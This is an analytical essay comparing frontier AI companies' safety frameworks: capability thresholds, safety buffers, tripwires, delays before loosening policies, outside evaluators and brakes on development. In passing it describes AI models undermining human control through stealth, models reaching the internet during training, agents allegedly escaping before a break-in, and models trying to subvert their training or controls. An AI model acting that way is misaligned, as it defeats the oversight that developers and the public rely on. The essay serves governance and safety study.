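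Anthropic tied its first threshold for autonomous replication to a particular set of tasks, so when it found better ones, it had to either use a worse test or depart from its own policy. A threshold that describes the outcome avoids this problem. Anthropic's current threshold for known biological weapons describes the help a science graduate would get, so the company can retire its test of DNA design without rewriting the threshold. Congress instead wrote the unit for the supercomputer limits into law.

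This flexibility gives the developer more room to make judgements that suit it. Anthropic accepts in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. A developer could limit the problem by publishing its current tests, and the scores that would count, before it tests a new model. It could still replace a test with a better one, but only before seeing the result.

### Doubt as a trigger

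If companies had waited for proof of danger, none of the three would have added its biological safeguards in 2025. Requiring developers to rule out danger lets them act on ambiguous results. It also rewards good testing, because a developer that tests badly can't clear its model.

The rule becomes a greater burden as models improve. Once every capable model passes the easy tests, developers can't rule out danger in any of them, and the safeguards become permanent. That is tolerable for a filter that imposes little burden, but at a 3 percent chance of danger, a pause that loses 1,000 units of value is worthwhile only if it prevents a loss of more than about 33,000. A pandemic might be that bad, but agreeing that the danger is uncertain is no longer enough to settle the decision. People also need an estimate of how likely the danger is, and failing to rule it out doesn't provide one.

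### Tracked Capability Levels

Google added an earlier set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to its framework in April 2026. A model at one of these levels could cause significant harm, whereas a model at a Critical Capability Level could cause severe harm. There are two so far:

- The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to create a material risk of a significant attack.
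- The model has enough stealth, and understands its own situation well enough, that without further safeguards Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

When a model reaches either level, Google develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk before releasing it. For the second level, it also assesses high-risk uses inside the company. At a Critical Capability Level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

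Google's alert thresholds only give early warning of a Critical Capability Level, whereas a Tracked Capability Level concerns a smaller danger that itself calls for safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's staff, makes this distinction and recommends that other companies consider similar levels. But the reviewer says Google doesn't explain the line between "significant" and "severe", and finds the definition of the second level notably vague because it doesn't indicate which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

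Google set no Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks, although it published the framework ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A company that adds lower capability levels only for the dangers it already watches most closely gets little protection against surprises.

Anthropic, by contrast, removed its lower threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, though it wrote in its July policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured ones. Each extra threshold needs its own definition and tests, so a company that found one hard to assess may not want to add another.

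### The safety buffer

How far below a threshold should preparation start? The distance has to cover the progress that models will make while the developer builds the safeguards, plus any error in measuring where they are now:

warning distance = rate of progress × time to build safeguards + measurement error

Suppose an index of ability rises 14 points a year, the safeguards take six months to build, and a score may be 3 points too low. The warning distance is 14 × 0.5 + 3 = 10 points. If the rate of progress doubles, the distance is 28 × 0.5 + 3 = 17 points.

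With a threshold at 170, the developer would start work on safeguards when a model scored 160, though its true level might already be 163. At the normal rate, models would reach 170 six months later, just as the safeguards were ready. They would reach it three months too early for the safeguards if the rate doubled.

The table adds a slower kind of safeguard. Twenty months is the time between Anthropic's first description of ASL-3 and its activation.

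| Progress per year | Time to build | Measurement error | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 6 months | 3 points | 10 points |
| 28 points | 6 months | 3 points | 17 points |
| 14 points | 20 months | 3 points | 26 points |
| 28 points | 20 months | 3 points | 50 points |

The developer must use the rate of progress it expects during the building period, which may be higher than the rate it has seen. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. For safeguards that take six months to build, this range gives a warning distance of 12 to 24 points. Measurement error may also grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

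Google's framework lets the company test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer too small. The company may also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. That can be a reasonable correction, but it lets the company postpone a warning it has just received.

The formula's more basic weakness is that someone must first decide where on the index the danger begins, which nobody could do for biology. The formula is more useful for automated AI research, where Anthropic already defines its threshold by a rate of progress.

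A warning also helps only if the developer uses the time it provides. OpenAI had six months between its first High rating for cyberattacks and its doubts about Astra, but did not publish a standard for Critical in that time.

### Responses written in advance

A developer that writes its response before a model reaches a capability threshold can't tailor that response to the model it wants to release, and it finds out sooner whether the response is possible. Google, however, says in its framework that it can't always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, so it may settle them only when a model reaches the threshold.

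Google has a point, since a detailed plan may be obsolete or impossible by the time anyone needs it, as Anthropic's higher security levels turned out to be. But a developer can write a default without knowing which ability will trigger it. The default should state which work stops, who can stop it and what evidence would allow it to restart.

OpenAI now has part of such a default for its offline training runs. A job halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures work the same way whether the model got out through hacking skill, a staff error or some method nobody has thought of.

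### A tripwire for the unexpected

A catch-all tripwire starts a response when something goes wrong or changes unusually fast, even if no threshold covers it. Any unauthorised access to an outside system might trigger an incident tripwire, and any model score far above the forecast might trigger a trend tripwire.

Incident tripwires have to cover training and testing as well as release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. The American state laws require companies to report serious incidents, but reporting an incident doesn't stop the work that caused it.

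A more sensitive trend tripwire catches a change sooner but raises more false alarms. In the example above, each score might be off by 3 points in either direction, so error alone could make progress between two models look 6 points larger than it was. A developer that wants no false alarms would therefore ignore any gain up to 6 points above the forecast. If progress then doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the excess grows by 14 points a year and takes about five months to reach 6, which uses up most of a six-month buffer.

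Pausing after every incident would also give staff a reason to look less closely or to classify incidents as harmless. The first response should therefore cause little disruption. The developer could stop only the affected kind of run, inform an outside body, and resume once it can explain what happened. Longer pauses would need more evidence.

### Tightening quickly, loosening slowly

Under this rule, a company can add a threshold or strengthen a safeguard immediately, but a change that weakens its policy takes effect only after a fixed delay and with the consent of someone outside the company. This addresses revisions made just before an obligation takes effect. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic's 14 May 2025 change to its insider rule would have taken effect on 12 August, so ASL-3 security, which began on 22 May, would have had to meet the old standard for its first 82 days.

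At present, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it can announce and apply a weaker rule on the same day. Anthropic comes closer to the idea in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. The company has promised to try not to make these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

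A delay keeps bad rules in force along with good ones, as the waiting period for the supercomputer limits did. And if a company knows that it can't easily undo a strict threshold, it may write a lenient one instead. Marking some thresholds as provisional, with a date when they lapse unless the company renews them, would reduce this problem.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the 1970s, American biologists learned to transfer genes between organisms, and they made strict rules for this work before they understood the danger. Nobody knew whether common gut bacteria carrying foreign genes might cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists met in Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on principles for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded much of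 the work, issued guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines sorted experiments by their suspected danger. Riskier ones required more secure laboratories, on a scale from P1 to P4, and in some cases bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for very potent toxins. A standing group, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised the director of NIH on changes to the rules. From the end of 1978, NIH had to invite public comment on major changes, and the committee included more people from outside science.

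Evidence then suggested that the rules were too strict. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not plausibly become a germ that causes epidemics. Two years later, researchers in a maximum-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines in steps, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

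The strict initial rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a British military laboratory to get the required level of containment. But NIH loosened the rules in response to evidence and after public notice, and it had no product waiting for release.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Researchers could test the main fear directly by putting the suspect bacteria into mice in a sealed laboratory. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test of whether an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon. The bacteria also stayed much the same from year to year, so a reassuring result in 1979 still applied in 1982, but a result about an AI model may be out of date within months. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, but private companies were outside its direct authority and followed the guidelines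 voluntarily. Today the leading AI developers are private companies.

The evidence on DNA was also mostly reassuring. The case shows that a committee can relax strict rules sensibly. It is much weaker evidence about whether a committee would tighten rules despite commercial pressure when the evidence becomes more worrying, as it has with cyberattacks.

### Who decides

In all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions on the company's risk reports.

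In the public version of the August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration below its threshold of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was defensible, but readers would have learned more if Anthropic had told them the figure was uncertain and close to two.

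Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. In June 2026 it proposed a law along these lines. The Decoder reports that the law would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. OpenAI supports both a California bill on independent safety assessments and mandatory national rules based on capabilities.

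Much of what such a system needs doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's legislative proposal for describing the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that everything else depends on.

Companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, and the team may publicly explain the limits of its access.

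Those limits are considerable. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

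METR had broader access to Anthropic's data and could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster. These redactions are a real drawback of outside review, because they leave the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement, since METR has no product to sell. But METR and the organisations at OpenAI mainly provide evidence, and cannot declare a threshold crossed or stop a model.

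### Brakes that need no list of abilities

Three other proposals would slow or stop development without naming the dangerous abilities first.

A safety case puts the whole burden on the developer, which must argue from evidence that training or releasing a model is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. OpenAI wants something similar for frontier training runs but calls it an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

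Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With no agreed standard and strong pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve weak arguments. Westover also compares pacing by safety cases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, since the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A safety buffer is meant to allow for this delay, but it works only if the developer knows roughly where the danger begins. The first objection is harder to answer. A safety case requires the developer to rule out danger and a judge to assess the argument, so it is only as good as the tests and the judge's independence.

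A compute cap limits the computing power companies can use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all their computing work, sort it by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power on research that improves capabilities. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

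A cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research still lets the amount grow. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power used for the largest training runs has, capabilities research would have as much as before in about a year. The cap also depends on how "capabilities" research is defined. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't draw a crisp line around it, and much safety research improves models too.

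The third proposal is a wait before a new model helps to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejected a general pause but proposed a legally required wait for models with significantly greater capabilities. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

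The wait would slow progress less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that waiting 60 days before using each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. Even if research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, six generations of models would add only 84 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer wholly inadequate.

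| Brake | What it restricts | Estimated delay | What someone must define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Training or release without a convincing argument | Depends on the judge | A convincing argument |
| Compute cap of 15 percent | Computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Capabilities research |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model in AI research | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research | "Significantly greater" capabilities |
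| Wait of 14 days | Same | About 2 weeks before the same point | A model that "advances the frontier" |

The last two delays come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and assume that the wait applies throughout the acceleration. The estimates don't independently confirm one another, because Lifland, Larsen and Dean published theirs through the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown, and Gould and Bostock used the project's model.

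A waiting period also gives people time to test a model before it starts doing important work inside the company, a benefit these figures leave out. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview one day of review before wide internal use. Fourteen days would allow a much more thorough review, and 60 would allow outsiders to take part. This testing may matter more than the delay itself, although the waiting period would have to apply to uses beyond AI research to protect the company's other systems.

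None of the three brakes indicates which safeguards a developer should build, so they would work better alongside specific thresholds than in place of them. They also slow harmless and beneficial progress along with dangerous progress.

### The rules applied to the three cases

In the table, "change" means the rule would have altered a decision or a date on the public record. "Conjecture" marks effects that depend on what people would then have done. "In use" means at least one company already followed the rule. The row on loosening assumes a 90-day delay.

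| Rule | Biology | Automated AI research | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome, keep tests replaceable | In use: the thresholds outlasted several tests | No change: Anthropic kept rewriting the outcome itself | In use: OpenAI's thresholds already described outcomes |
| Rule danger out | In use: three companies added safeguards without proof | Change: Anthropic would have had to treat its threshold as met by August 2026. Conjecture: stronger safeguards | In use: OpenAI acted on Astra 25 days before confirming that it was Critical |
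| Lower level for preparation | In use: Google DeepMind's alert led to safeguards. Conjecture: earlier laboratory trials elsewhere | Change: Anthropic would still have to judge whether its models can replace junior researchers. Conjecture: any effect on safeguards | In use at OpenAI, but it did not produce a standard for Critical. Conjecture: better preparation at Anthropic |
| Response written in advance | In use: Anthropic described ASL-3 twenty months before activating it | Conjecture: security against states may not have been achievable | Change: OpenAI would have had a standard for Critical before Astra. Conjecture: a later release |
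| Catch-all tripwire | No known effect | Conjecture: an earlier review, after OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling faster in February 2026 | Change: Anthropic would have had a stated response to the jump in Mythos Preview's ability. Conjecture: OpenAI might have stopped its tests before the July break-in, if agents had escaped earlier, as California alleges |
| Loosen only after delay and outside approval | Change: the old insider rule would have applied when ASL-3 began. Conjecture: any gain in safety | Change: the duty to pause would have lasted until at least late May 2026. Conjecture: an actual pause | Conjecture: an outside body might have kept the cyber threshold that Anthropic dropped in October 2024 |
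| Outside decision | Conjecture: an outsider would have faced the same ambiguous tests | Conjecture: a clearer public statement, but perhaps the same verdict, since most of METR's researchers leaned against a crossing | Conjecture: an outsider might have asked for more before approving Astra's safeguards |
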